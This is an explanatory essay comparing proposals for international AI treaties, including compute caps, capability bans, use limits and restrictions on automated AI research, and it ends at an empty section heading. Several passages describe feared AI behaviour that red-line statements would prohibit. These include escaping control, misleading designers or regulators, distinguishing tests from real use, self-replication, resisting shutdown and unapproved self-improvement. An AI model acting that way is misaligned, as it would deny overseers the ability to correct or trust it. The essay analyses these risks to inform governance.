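# Which AI capabilities an international regime should restrict, and whether to target automated AI research

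## What a restriction on AI can act on

International control of artificial intelligence means agreements between states that limit the development of AI, much as arms control treaties limit weapons. Most advocates worry about the strongest general-purpose systems, which could help people carry out cyberattacks or make biological weapons and might escape human control, though experts dispute this last scenario most. The proposals vary in strictness and in what they would restrict. Some would cap the computing power used to make an AI model, some would forbid models with particular abilities, and some would stop companies from using AI to build better AI. A company could obey one of these rules while breaking another because of how developers make models.

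### How developers make a frontier model

The AI models at issue are neural networks. Each is a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, that turn an input such as a question into an output such as an answer. Developers find the weights through training, in which a program repeatedly shows the network an example, compares its output with the right one, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. Frontier training means training the most capable general-purpose models of the day. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 experts, estimates that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

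Pre-training comes first and requires so much computation that it occupies tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. Developers gather text, images and audio, remove duplicates and harmful material, and train the network on the rest. During this stage, a language model predicts the next fragment of text trillions of times. The resulting base model has learned a great deal about the world but is not yet very useful as an assistant.

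Post-training makes the base model useful. Developers train it further on chosen examples or by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task and a reward signal strengthens whatever worked. The reward may come from human ratings or, for mathematics and code, from a program that checks the answer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that since January 2025, gains in capability had come increasingly from post-training and from letting models compute for longer while they answer, rather than from larger models alone.

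Deployment is the use of the finished model by customers or the developer's own staff. Outsiders know especially little about the systems that companies run internally, which do most of the AI work on AI. The model's weights are a file, so a developer can run thousands of copies at once, but it can never recall the file after publishing it.

Chips do the arithmetic, and data supplies the examples. Algorithms, meaning the network's design and the training method, determine how much capability a given quantity of chips and data will yield. Researchers and engineers find better algorithms largely by trying ideas in small experiments, which also use chips. A better algorithm lets a developer get the same capability with less computing, which is called algorithmic progress. Automated AI research would replace these researchers and engineers with AI systems. If AI systems also designed chips, they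 would improve a second input. The models they helped build could then take over both the research and the chip design, a loop called recursive self-improvement (RSI).

### Counting training compute

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation. A rule of thumb gives the figure for a language model:

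training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a fragment of text, usually a little shorter than a word. The 6 is roughly the number of operations training takes per parameter for each token. To make a prediction, the network uses each parameter for about one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2 operations. Working out how each parameter should change takes roughly twice as many, which adds 4.

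DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from the end of 2024, on 14.8 trillion tokens. The model uses only about 37 billion of its parameters on any one token, and the rule counts only these active parameters. It gives 6 × (3.7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.48 × 10¹³), or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. DeepSeek later trained the same base model further to make a reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft agreement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, puts R1 at about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is close to the rule's result for V3.

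FLOP measures an amount of work and FLOP/s a speed, but people often confuse the two. A leading chip of that period is rated at about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s and reaches perhaps 40% of that in practice, so 2,000 of them would need about seven weeks for the DeepSeek-V3 run. Regulators like to measure FLOP partly because thousands of chips running for weeks are hard to hide. The count is less straightforward than the formula suggests, though. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025), a review of treaty proposals, notes a disagreement over whether a legal limit should cover only pre-training or also the compute used for post-training and for running the finished model.

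### Four targets

A compute threshold acts on the size of a training run. If a run would use more than a set amount of compute, the developer must report it, get a licence for it or abandon it. The rule applies before anyone knows what the model will be able to do. It assumes that bigger runs tend to produce more capable models and that more capable models tend to be more dangerous. Neither assumption always holds, and Scholefield and colleagues therefore treat the threshold as an "initial filter" that picks out models for closer scrutiny. A developer can get around the filter through distillation, which means training a small model on the outputs of a stronger one. The small model gains some of the stronger model's ability with far less compute.

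A capability ban acts on what the finished model can do. It forbids building or releasing AI that can, for instance, guide a novice through making a pathogen, however much compute went into it. This is closer to what people fear, but it depends on tests for the ability, which are immature. Scholefield and colleagues report that a model that fails a test for a dangerous ability is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes may still be harmless, because a model that can answer questions about biology may not be able to help an amateur make a weapon. Models have also become better at distinguishing tests from real use, which makes a reassuring result harder to trust.

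A use limit restricts what people do with a model rather than the model itself, and here it would restrict using models to improve future ones. A company could still use a model to draft contracts, but not to propose changes to its successor's training. *We must pressure AI companies* (Brakel, 2026), a statement from the campaigning group the Future of Life Institute, called for an immediate limit of this kind. A report by the Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank, describes a milder version. Analysts would specify which automated research activities are likely to pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. Once a company crossed a threshold, incentives would encourage it to shift chips and staff towards safety research or towards spreading existing AI. Both versions depend on knowing how a company uses its models internally.

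Restricted research is the broadest target, because the rule applies to the work whether a human or a machine does it. *Article VIII* of a draft treaty on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* covers better methods for creating frontier models, new approaches to AI beyond machine learning, and the design and manufacture of better AI chips. Even a professor working at a whiteboard could violate it. It also covers training methods that spread a run over many sites or over consumer hardware, since those would let developers evade inspectors who monitor large data centres.

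### One act under four rules

Suppose a company has just finished its newest model and sets thousands of copies to work on the training method for the next one. The copies propose changes, write the code, run small experiments and arrive at a method that produces the same ability with half the compute, all before the next large training run starts. This is not far from current practice. *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* (2026), from the AI governance research centre GovAI, describes AI as already playing a major role in building AI.

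| Rule | Does the company break it? | And if human staff had designed the method? |
|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | No, so long as each experiment stays below the limit | No |
| Capability ban | Only if the ban names the ability to do AI research | Same answer, because the model exists either way |
| Use limit | Yes | No |
| Restricted research | Yes | Yes |

The compute threshold is less effective than the table suggests. Once the company has its new recipe, a training run just under the limit produces a model that used to require twice as much compute as the limit allows. The automated work has therefore weakened the cap without breaching it. This is why Scher and colleagues pair their cap with research restrictions.

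The other rules differ in when the company breaks them. Under a capability ban that names AI research, the company broke the law when it built the model, before using it for anything. Under a use limit, the offence starts with the design work, and the company can end it in an afternoon by reassigning the copies. An inspector would need access to the model to enforce the ban, and to the company's internal logs to enforce the use limit. Real cases would also be less clear-cut than this one. If an engineer chose the idea and the model did everything else, for example, a use limit would have to say whether that was enough human involvement to make the work permissible.

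### Why the rules would have to be international

A country that adopts one of these rules alone gives away its lead and gets little safety in return, because the dangerous system still arrives from somewhere else. Scher and colleagues guessed in late 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If both countries paused without wider enforcement, they guessed, the next contender would take perhaps a couple of years to catch up. Rival governments can all see this, so even those that would welcome a joint slowdown have reason not to go first. Scholefield and colleagues add that AI's harms cross borders and its hardware supply chain is global, which makes compliance hard for any one state to check. The argument is weaker where the leader is far ahead, because a cautious country could use some of that time to work on safety and still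 stay in front. IFP wants to extend the American lead partly for that reason, though a six-month lead would leave little time for such work.

As of December 2026, no binding treaty restricts any of the four targets. The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI is a treaty, but it covers human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The European Union's AI Act attaches duties to models from very large training runs, but it is the law of one bloc. The Paris Call of November 2026 contains no shared risk limits, and neither the United States nor China signed it (Stanciuc, *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, 2026). The two countries' presidents agreed that month that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). That agreement limits a use of AI unrelated to AI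 research, and it is an understanding between leaders rather than a treaty.

### Broad or narrow

A regime could combine several of these targets, as the main proposals do. Scher and colleagues would stop frontier training in general, with a cap that applies to every large run, whatever the model is for, and research restrictions that keep better methods from undermining the cap. *International AI projects should promote differential AI development*, a short note from the research organisation Forethought, is much narrower. It would give an international project a monopoly only on runs that both exceed a compute threshold and aim at AI that can meaningfully automate machine learning research or chip design, or that can produce other potentially catastrophic technologies such as engineered pathogens. Companies could still train large models for other purposes, and governments would subsidise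 the kinds that help society cope, such as AI for forecasting.

The disagreement over whether to restrict frontier training in general, or only the automation of AI research and chip design, starts from different views of the danger. Forethought is worried mainly about speed. In its view, fully automating AI research would probably make progress extremely fast, leave little time to respond, and let a small lead grow into a decisive one. If that is right, a general ban gives up useful AI for little extra safety. Scher and colleagues regard superintelligence itself as the threat, however it is reached, and they prefer to set the limit on training low because nobody knows what scale would produce dangerous abilities. Forethought concedes that the narrow approach has a practical weakness: someone might turn a permitted model into a forbidden one with modest further training. The choice therefore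 depends partly on whether automated research would have the effects Forethought expects, and partly on whether a rule could separate it from the rest of frontier AI.

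## Caps on training compute, and the research bans that support them

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has drafted a treaty for the broad option. Scher and colleagues released the draft in November 2025 with a commentary on its fifteen articles, and they describe its numbers as best guesses that negotiators would have to revise. The treaty would cap training compute and ban certain research. The research ban is more controversial, and Scher and colleagues include it because a cap alone would become ineffective within a few years.

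### What the MIRI draft forbids

Article I commits each party not to build artificial superintelligence and not to permit work that materially advances towards it. Article II defines superintelligence as AI with enough superhuman ability to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody could apply that test before a model exists, and applying it afterwards would be too late, so the draft limits compute instead. It treats anyone who exceeds the limits without permission as trying to build superintelligence, whatever they intended.

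Under Article III, the United States and China would run the agreement through an Executive Council, which would decide by consensus and could admit other members later. An agency called the Coalition Technical Body would do the daily work, and either government could veto its decisions.

Article IV bans any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit dangerous abilities directly, but nobody can confidently predict what a model will be able to do before it is trained, so they use compute as a proxy. They set the cap slightly below the roughly 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP used to train DeepSeek-V3, which was near the state of the art in August 2025. They expected models trained under the cap with the methods of that time to be safe, and they wanted some margin in case methods improved. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 is a precedent for setting limits below existing practice.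 It obliged the United States and other naval powers to scrap dozens of large warships.

A lower limit of 10²³ FLOP applies to post-training, especially further training of existing models. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, and many have published weights. A treaty cannot recall published weights, but it can still stop people from using large amounts of compute to improve those models.

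Training runs above 10²² FLOP but below the banned levels need permission. The developer must first submit the training code, the data and an estimate of the compute, and inspectors from both the United States and China must approve the run in writing, on site. The run may use only techniques from an approved list. The agency can ask for copies of the model partway through and can order a halt. Runs below 10²² FLOP have no oversight, because models of that size had so far seemed harmless and hobbyists would be unlikely to exceed that threshold by accident. By monitoring runs just above the threshold, the agency would also learn how much capability a given amount of compute now produces, which it needs to know to reset the limits.

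### Checking the arithmetic on 16 chips

The 10²² line goes together with a rule about hardware. Article V requires every cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 together in 2025, to sit in a declared and monitored site. Scher and colleagues say that 16 H100s would reach 10²² FLOP in about a week. The sum is:

time = FLOP ÷ (number of chips × speed per chip × share of that speed achieved)

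Article II rates an H100 at 989 × 10¹² FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic. At half that speed, the run takes 14.6 days. The authors get 7.3 days by also assuming half the rated speed, but in 8-bit arithmetic, which the chip performs about twice as fast. They call these assumptions realistic but optimistic. The assumptions are also consistent with the draft's counting rule, which counts an 8-bit operation in full. So the claim holds, though a less skilled team using 16-bit arithmetic at 40% of the rated speed would need about 18 days.

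On the same optimistic assumptions, the 16 chips would need two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, which is slow enough to deter most violators. The limit on post-training is less secure. The chips would reach the forbidden level of 10²³ FLOP in about 73 days, so someone could download an open model such as OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B and train it that far on hardware that nobody monitors. The run would be illegal from the first week, since it would need permission above 10²² FLOP, but the authorities would have to learn of it some other way. Article IV also sets its limits per run and has no rule for adding up successive runs on the same model.

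Most of the remaining articles concern enforcement and cover chip tracking, inspections, disputes and tests of new models. Article XII goes furthest by allowing parties, if sanctions and diplomacy fail, to sabotage or bomb the hardware of anyone building superintelligence, including states that never signed.

### Where other proposals draw the line

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares the MIRI limits with those in three other proposals from 2025: *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* by Al Ramiah and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues, and *Keep the Future Human* by Aguirre. Some of these also limit hardware speed, measured in FLOP/s.

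| Proposal | Training ban above (FLOP) | Licence or monitoring above (FLOP) | Hardware ban above (FLOP/s) | Hardware licence or monitoring above (FLOP/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ (post-training: 10²³) | 10²² | None | 1.6 × 10¹⁶ (16 H100s) |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ | None | None | None |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10²⁷ | 10²⁵ | 10¹⁹ | 10¹⁷ |
| Aguirre | 10²⁷ | 10²⁵ | 10²⁰ | 10¹⁸ |

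The compute thresholds for the bans differ by a factor of a thousand. MIRI's *Summary* of its draft puts the number of models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP at about 30 as of 2025, the earliest being GPT-4. A ban at 10²⁵ FLOP would therefore stop new models of GPT-4's size, and MIRI's ban would stop smaller ones too. Miotti and colleagues and Aguirre would let developers with a licence train models with up to 10²⁷ FLOP, a hundred times as much. In 2023, Miotti co-wrote a treaty draft with a threshold of 10²¹ FLOP, a millionth of the later ban in *A Narrow Path*.

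The speed limits determine how fast someone could break the training ban. Hardware running continuously at 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, the limit set by Miotti and colleagues, would take about three years to reach 10²⁷ FLOP. At Aguirre's limit it would take less than four months, which gives other governments much less time to notice and respond.

### A treaty that waits for evidence of danger

Scholefield and colleagues propose a treaty that would require audits of developers who cross a compute threshold, but would not ban training at any size. AI safety institutes, the government bodies that several countries have set up to test models, would set and revise the threshold. They would examine each model at intervals during its development, with access to its inner workings, and member states would have to halt the work if the institutes found an unacceptable risk. Accredited private firms would audit the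 developer's security and management. The treaty would ideally cover both military and civilian models. Unlike several earlier proposals, it does not exempt an international laboratory from its limits.

If most large models turn out to be safe, this would block far less development than the MIRI draft, because those models can go ahead. Its weak point is that the testing is still immature. Scholefield and colleagues cite the UK's institute as saying that its tests cannot certify a system as safe. Their treaty is also unclear about what happens when results are inconclusive, as many would be with tests this immature. It says that the institutes should be convinced that a model poses no unacceptable risk, which puts the burden of proof on the developer. But the duty to pause arises only once the institutes determine that the risk is unacceptable, which puts the burden on the institutes.

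The two designs also differ in timing. An audit can find a dangerous ability only in a model that already has it. Scher and colleagues want to halt development before that point. Once such a model exists, controls have to cover everyone who might run it, and running a model takes far fewer chips than training one.

### Why a fixed cap weakens

Better methods weaken a cap without breaching it, and the effect compounds. Suppose that improvements halve the compute needed for a given capability every eight months. Four years contain six such periods, so the requirement falls by a factor of 2⁶, or 64. A developer who stays exactly at a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP can then build what would have taken 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP when the treaty began. More generally, if the requirement falls by a factor of r each year:

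equivalent compute after t years = cap × rᵗ

Estimates of r vary widely, and *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) gives a range from 3 to 60. The low figure comes from a 2024 study by Ho and colleagues and is also used by Scher and colleagues. An r of 3 means a halving about every 7.6 months, close to the example above, and an 81-fold reduction over four years.

The high figure cannot plausibly describe a lasting trend. Sixtyfold a year for four years is a gain of about 13 million times, enough for a single H100 to train a model like DeepSeek-V3 in about ten minutes. The figure may describe a burst of progress, or a particular way of measuring it. Even the low figure could overstate progress under a treaty, because it reflects years in which developers were free to run ever larger experiments, and a cap would stop the largest of these.

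Even at the low figure of threefold a year, progress has used up the margin that Scher and colleagues left for better methods, before any government has taken up their draft. They set their ban using models from August 2025, sixteen months ago. At that rate, a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP can now achieve what took about 4.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP then, which is more than DeepSeek-V3 used. They expected something like this and made the numbers easy to change.

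Governments could keep lowering the cap, and most proposals provide for it. Scholefield and colleagues found suggestions ranging from a yearly conference to a review every couple of months. In the MIRI draft, the head of the agency can change a limit immediately for thirty days, after which the Council must agree. But governments could not lower the cap forever. If it had to fall threefold a year, a ban that starts at 10²⁴ FLOP would reach 10²² in a little over four years, and 16 chips can do that much work in a week or two. MIRI compares such a cluster to the one at a well-funded university lab. Enforcement would also get harder as the forbidden runs shrank, because smaller sites could host them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect hidden sites with fewer than about 10,000 H100s to be difficult to find. Eventually a dangerous run might fit on consumer computers, and Scher and colleagues doubt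 that anyone could or should monitor those.

### Capability that the count misses

Post-training also weakens the link between compute and capability, because it can add a great deal of skill with a small fraction of the compute originally used to train the model. The MIRI draft therefore counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as training, with a tighter limit of 10²³ FLOP. Like the main cap, this limit becomes less effective as methods improve. If someone finds a way to get more out of each unit of reinforcement learning, developers could build more capable systems from the dozens of published models above 10²⁴ FLOP without breaking a rule.

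A cap on training compute does not count the computation used when a model runs. A reasoning model that works on a problem for an hour can solve things it could not solve in a minute, with the same training compute. Better prompting has a similar effect. The draft's definition of training methods excludes prompting, though the agency would monitor how much people can get out of old models. Barnett notes that if dangerous results require a very large amount of computation at the time of use, they may also require a large cluster, which inspectors would already be watching. But inspectors would then have to examine what a model was doing, which is harder than telling training apart from ordinary use.

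### Article VIII and restricted research

Scher and colleagues conclude that capping compute without restricting research into better methods would only slow progress. They consider three ways better methods could reduce the compute needed. The steady trend, a reduction of about threefold a year, would at least give some warning. A sudden jump might give none. Ho and colleagues estimate, for example, that the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, alone cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2. An approach outside deep learning might need so little compute that a cap would not restrict it.

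Article VIII therefore restricts the research itself. It covers:

- better methods for training general-purpose AI, if they would significantly raise capability towards superintelligence or dramatically cut the compute required
- ways of spreading training over many sites so that it could happen outside monitored facilities, and methods designed to get around the caps
- advances in making AI chips
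- the design of faster or more efficient AI chips.

The last two items are included partly because more efficient chips would make a secret data centre easier to hide. The version of *Article VIII* on the book's website is broader, since it omits the qualifiers "significantly" and "dramatically" and explicitly covers approaches beyond machine learning. The qualifiers in Scher and colleagues' draft leave more room for ordinary work, but a division of the agency would have to interpret them when sorting restricted research into a controlled class, which may continue under monitoring, and a banned class.

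The article applies to both human and AI researchers, because a better method weakens the cap just as much whoever finds it. Parties also may not fund, host, supervise, teach or publish banned research. The list of approved techniques in Article IV helps enforce the ban. A team that discovered a better method in secret could not openly use it in any run above 10²² FLOP, and an unfamiliar technique in the training code would be evidence that someone had broken the research ban.

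Work that needs few people and little hardware could still escape detection. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies would probably notice a large secret programme, but they admit that agencies might miss a handful of researchers working on an alternative to deep learning. The research ban is therefore weakest against the kind of discovery that would most undermine the cap.

### Objections to the broad option

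The simplest objection to a general cap is that it stops useful systems along with dangerous ones. To limit this loss, the draft treaty would let people keep using existing models and allow research on specific applications such as medical diagnosis, drug discovery and climate modelling. The agency could also exempt particular projects, including self-driving cars and medical technology, even above 10²⁴ FLOP. These provisions would not preserve benefits that depend on a better general-purpose model, because the treaty is meant to prevent such models. Some critics would rather use stronger AI to build defences. Scher and colleagues reply that some attacks, perhaps including biological ones, may be too hard to defend against, and that even where defences eventually succeed, there may be a dangerous period before they do.

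Those proposing the treaty accept that it would forgo real benefits, give up the American lead and impose costs on industry, but they argue that even a 10% chance of human extinction would justify a halt. They cite a 2023 survey of researchers in which 38% of respondents put the chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, at 10% or more, though most put it lower. Someone who thinks the chance is a tenth of a percent, or who expects a narrower rule to remove most of the risk, has much less reason to support the treaty.

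Restrictions on research raise a different problem because they limit what scientists may study and say. Scher and colleagues say such limits are normally a bad idea but defend them here as a practical necessity. They offer several precedents. The US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made certain nuclear information secret from the moment anyone produced it, including in private industry. The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets the government forbid inventors from publishing or even using their own inventions. At the Asilomar conference in 1975, biologists themselves agreed to avoid some experiments with recombinant DNA.

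These precedents show that governments can restrict research, but they give less reason to think the restrictions would last. American courts never settled whether secrecy from birth is compatible with free speech, because the government dropped the 1979 case that might have tested it. Export rules restricted cryptography only until 1996, and cryptography is perhaps the example most like AI, because knowledge of it was spread across companies and universities. Asilomar depended on researchers who shared the worry. The number of people affected also depends on whom the restrictions cover. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom a few hundred may be critical, but about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences. A ban on publishing would affect most of the field even if only a few hundred people could do the work it is meant to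 stop.

### When a cap would end

The draft has no expiry date. Scher and colleagues think a halt might have to last for decades, and they suggest what could justify lifting it: a research field with a years-long record of solving AI safety problems, agreement among experts that the methods would work on superintelligence, strong controls on misuse, and a cautious development project under global monitoring. They caution against relying on AI systems to shorten the wait by doing the safety research. Early systems may be unable to solve the problem or may not be trustworthy enough to work on it, they argue, and building stronger ones for the purpose would bring back the original danger.

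Treaties are normally open-ended. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, surveyed arms control and environmental agreements from the Washington Naval Treaty to the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, and found that none sets conditions for ending the whole treaty. Most include terms for an unhappy member to leave. Finke still thinks an AI agreement needs a plan for ending, because its members would give up economic gains under a cap and want to recover them once it was safe. They could lift the cap gradually, through a series of increases.

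Among possible conditions for lifting the cap, those that best track the danger are hard to check. A fixed term, such as five years, is easy to check, but it could end before AI has become safe to build, and companies that expected the cap to lapse could spend the time preparing to race. A council of experts could judge the danger directly, but governments might disagree with it about, say, how to weigh mass unemployment against loss of control, or might refuse to hand over the decision at all. Finke also considers a list of technical problems for researchers to solve, like the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics. That would be easier to check, but developers would have a strong incentive to satisfy the list without removing the underlying danger.

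Finke recommends a fixed period during which a new organisation works out the conditions for safe development, with a right to withdraw in extraordinary circumstances. The proposal leaves open when AI would be safe enough, but it gives the organisation a deadline for answering that question. The MIRI draft has a review conference every three years but no comparable deadline. Raising a limit requires the consent of both the United States and China, so either could keep the cap in place indefinitely.

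Easy withdrawal makes states more likely to join a treaty, but makes the treaty less likely to hold. Finke suggests four months' notice, based on the fastest construction of a frontier data centre to date, so that members could leave in time to stay ahead if an outsider started to build one. The MIRI draft requires twelve months, during which the departing state must give up or disable its large chip clusters. That state could still be a target of military action afterwards. A government that doubted the danger would be unlikely to accept those terms, but under Finke's terms a member could be training again within months of changing its mind.

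### Whether governments can wait

Barnett argues that if these drawbacks lead a government to delay a cap until the danger is clear, it may no longer be able to impose one. He lists fifteen developments that would make restraint harder, from chip smuggling to public dependence on AI, and classes five of them as almost impossible to reverse. Two of the five are the discovery of a better training method and of a radically cheaper approach to AI, since neither could be undone. The other three are that someone builds a dangerous model, that its weights get out, and that it begins to spread on its own. Building one is enough to cause lasting trouble, because ordinary training leaves copies on many machines and no developer can currently prove to a rival state that it has deleted them all.

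There would also be no clear signal that time was running out, because nobody knows how many untracked chips are too many, or how to tell in advance that a model will be able to advance AI research by itself. Barnett therefore wants governments to act early, but he recommends steps much milder than a cap: tracking existing chips, keeping chip production concentrated in a few places, developing ways to monitor how chips are used, requiring companies to report on their models' abilities, and starting talks between the United States and China. Barnett works at MIRI and uses its draft as his model of restraint, so his paper is not independent support for that design. His case for keeping the option open is stronger than the case for using it, because the same preparations would also help a government that only wanted to slow AI down or steer it.

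Scher and colleagues would let people keep running existing models because, as of August 2025, those models did not obviously seem able to do much to advance superintelligence. That reason may no longer hold. According to GovAI, AI now plays a major role in building AI. If so, a cap that took effect today would leave companies with models that could do restricted research on permitted hardware. Article VIII would forbid that work, but inspectors could enforce the ban only if they could see what companies were asking their models to do.

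## Bans on particular capabilities, including the ability to do AI research

A cap on training compute treats a model for cancer screening and a model for designing viruses alike if they take the same amount of computing to train. A selective regime would ban only the abilities that governments fear. Since 2024, scientists, campaigners and former politicians have published several lists of such abilities. The lists largely agree about weapons and cyberattacks, but they differ on whether to forbid AI that improves AI and on what is wrong with it.

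### What the lists name

The *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) came out of a Beijing meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of talks between Chinese and Western scientists. It sets five red lines. No AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without human approval and assistance, or to carry out seriously damaging cyberattacks on its own. None should unduly increase its own power, or give substantial help to people designing weapons of mass destruction. None should be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it might cross the other lines. The other rules would be hard to enforce without this last one, because regulators would check compliance mainly by testing models.

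The line on self-improvement also covers creating new systems of similar or greater ability, so a model that trained a different and better model would break it, even if the first model never changed. The line requires human assistance as well as approval, so a manager's sign-off on a fully automated research project would not be enough.

The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, which campaigners launched at the UN General Assembly in September 2025, does not specify which capabilities to forbid. It calls for governments to agree on red lines by the end of 2026, and as of early December they had not done so. The campaign's website lists examples without endorsing any of them. Some restrict uses, such as handing nuclear launch decisions to AI. Others restrict what systems can do, and one of these would prohibit AI that can replicate or significantly improve itself without explicit human authorisation.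 The campaign credits this line to Chinese and American scientists, but its version omits the Beijing statement's requirement for human assistance, so authorisation alone would be enough.

Organisers tend to leave out self-improvement when they summarise the risks. The campaign has held six workshops in five countries and reports that the same six concerns came up at each: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks, lethal autonomous weapons, mass manipulation and children's safety. The Inter-Parliamentary Union's notice for a session on setting limits to extreme AI risks lists four risks, and self-improvement is not among them either. The organisers may have counted it under loss of control. The workshops are limited evidence of agreement between states, because the campaign ran them itself.

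The best-known statement calls for a ban on a level of ability rather than a particular skill. On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, which Bloomberg Government's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) describes as AI vastly more capable than humans. The prohibition would last until there was "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter reports that more than 50,000 people soon signed. It also reports the main criticism, made by Dean Ball and others, that the statement does not explain how to carry out a ban. Scott Alexander and others replied that a show of consensus gives people a reason to work out the details. The statement does not mention self-improvement, so a company could automate all its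 research and still comply until it produced a superintelligence.

Several declarations from 2026 address AI self-improvement. The Future of Life Institute's *Pro-Human AI Declaration* repeats the call for a prohibition on superintelligence and adds that developers must not design systems that can replicate themselves, autonomously improve themselves or resist shutdown. Hardin (2026), in *Statement of Shared Principles on AI*, describes the coalition behind that declaration as including faith groups, labour unions and conservative media figures. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Rome Declaration for an Unarmed and Disarming Peace* (2026) is more permissive, opposing fully automated self-improvement only where nobody can monitor and halt it. The Elders, a group of former world leaders, have published the same clause in a declaration on AI and nuclear weapons.

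### Two broader schemes

*A Narrow Path*, a plan by Miotti and colleagues to prevent superintelligence for twenty years, includes the condition that no AI may improve another AI. Read literally, this would outlaw much ordinary software, since programmers have long used automatic tools to tune training runs. The plan therefore limits the condition to "found systems", which developers obtain through mathematical optimisation rather than by writing the code themselves. When Miotti and colleagues presented the plan online, one reader doubted that the definition helped much, because optimisation also produces the weights of ChatGPT and nearly every other useful AI system. The condition would indeed still cover most of modern AI. It does exempt hand-written tools, so a company could keep its old tuning scripts, though it could not ask a language model to improve them.

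*Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) defines dangerous AI by a combination of three properties instead of a list of capabilities. A system has strong autonomy if it can carry out long tasks without much human oversight, strong generality if it can do many things its developers did not specifically train it for, and strong intelligence if it matches human experts at what it does best. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, is highly intelligent in this sense but not general. GPT-4 is general but neither autonomous nor expert.

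The rules get stricter the more of these properties a system has. A developer would have to register a system with two of them before training it, and would need official approval of a safety plan before training one with all three. Developers would also be liable for any harm caused by a system with all three, even if they had not been careless. The outright ban covers only models that exceed his limits on training compute or operating speed, and it would last until governments agreed to lift it.

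Aguirre warns that AI able to improve itself could run away to superintelligence, but his recommendation to forbid systems that can do this autonomously appears only in a footnote. His main scheme could allow developers to train some of them. An autonomous and expert system that did only machine learning research would lack generality, so its developer could register it and then train it below the compute limits, though deploying it would require an approved safety case. Aguirre also warns that pushing hard on one property tends to increase the others, so such a system may never exist. But it would be the kind of AI that people who worry about automated research most want to restrict.

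Most of these documents treat self-improvement as a problem of human control, so they require that someone approve it, help with it, or be able to stop it. Those conditions are not enough if the worry is speed. A company whose staff approve every stage of an automated research programme, and can halt it at any time, might still make several years' progress in one year. Forethought's proposal is based on the concern about speed, so it would restrict the ability to do AI research even where people remain in charge.

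### The Forethought proposal

The philosopher William MacAskill wrote the note, which Forethought's *Articles by William MacAskill* dates to 26 January 2026. He describes it as work in progress from research he does not plan to continue. It is about differential AI development, which means holding back dangerous capabilities while speeding up those that help society cope with the risks. The concept adapts differential technological development, an older idea about influencing the order in which new technologies arrive.

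MacAskill's target is earlier plans for an international AI project, including his own, which would usually reserve all frontier training for the project. His argument in Forethought's note runs roughly as follows:

1. Once AI can fully automate AI research and development, its capabilities will probably improve extremely fast.
2. The main dangers come from this acceleration. It would take the world quickly from systems that are easy to control to ones that may not be, leave little time to deal with other upheavals, and could turn a small lead into a decisive one.
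3. Many other advanced capabilities are beneficial, and some would help people manage the dangerous ones.
4. Reserving all frontier training for one project would block the helpful capabilities along with the harmful.
5. Very large training runs are so expensive that only a handful of organisations can attempt them, so inspectors could watch each one closely.
6. The project should therefore have a monopoly only on runs that exceed a compute threshold and also aim at AI that can meaningfully automate machine learning research and engineering or chip design, or that can produce other potentially catastrophic technologies.

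The last part of the conclusion, which covers things like engineered pathogens, does not follow from the argument about speed, because an AI that helps someone make a pathogen is dangerous however fast AI is advancing. MacAskill has in effect combined a conventional red line on weapons with a new one on research.

A monopoly also differs from a ban because the project itself could build AI that automates research, and MacAskill expects it to. He sets out the wider plan in Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, which defines AGI (artificial general intelligence) as AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people. Without competitors, the project could slow down at the most dangerous stage, and he thinks even pauses of a few months could be hugely valuable. Signatories of the superintelligence statement want nobody to go through that stage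 until scientists agree it is safe.

Scher and colleagues would reject the claim that the main dangers come from acceleration. They think superintelligence would be just as dangerous if human researchers took twenty years to build it, and MacAskill's rule would not stop those researchers. The rule would give everyone more time, which is valuable if governments and safety researchers use it well. In a footnote to the Forethought plan, MacAskill writes that he now thinks it more likely that the acceleration will be relatively muted and that ordinary commercial incentives will lead companies to make AI safe. This made him more hesitant about an international project. It also weakens the case for singling out AI research, because that case depends mostly on speed.

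### Permission or prohibition

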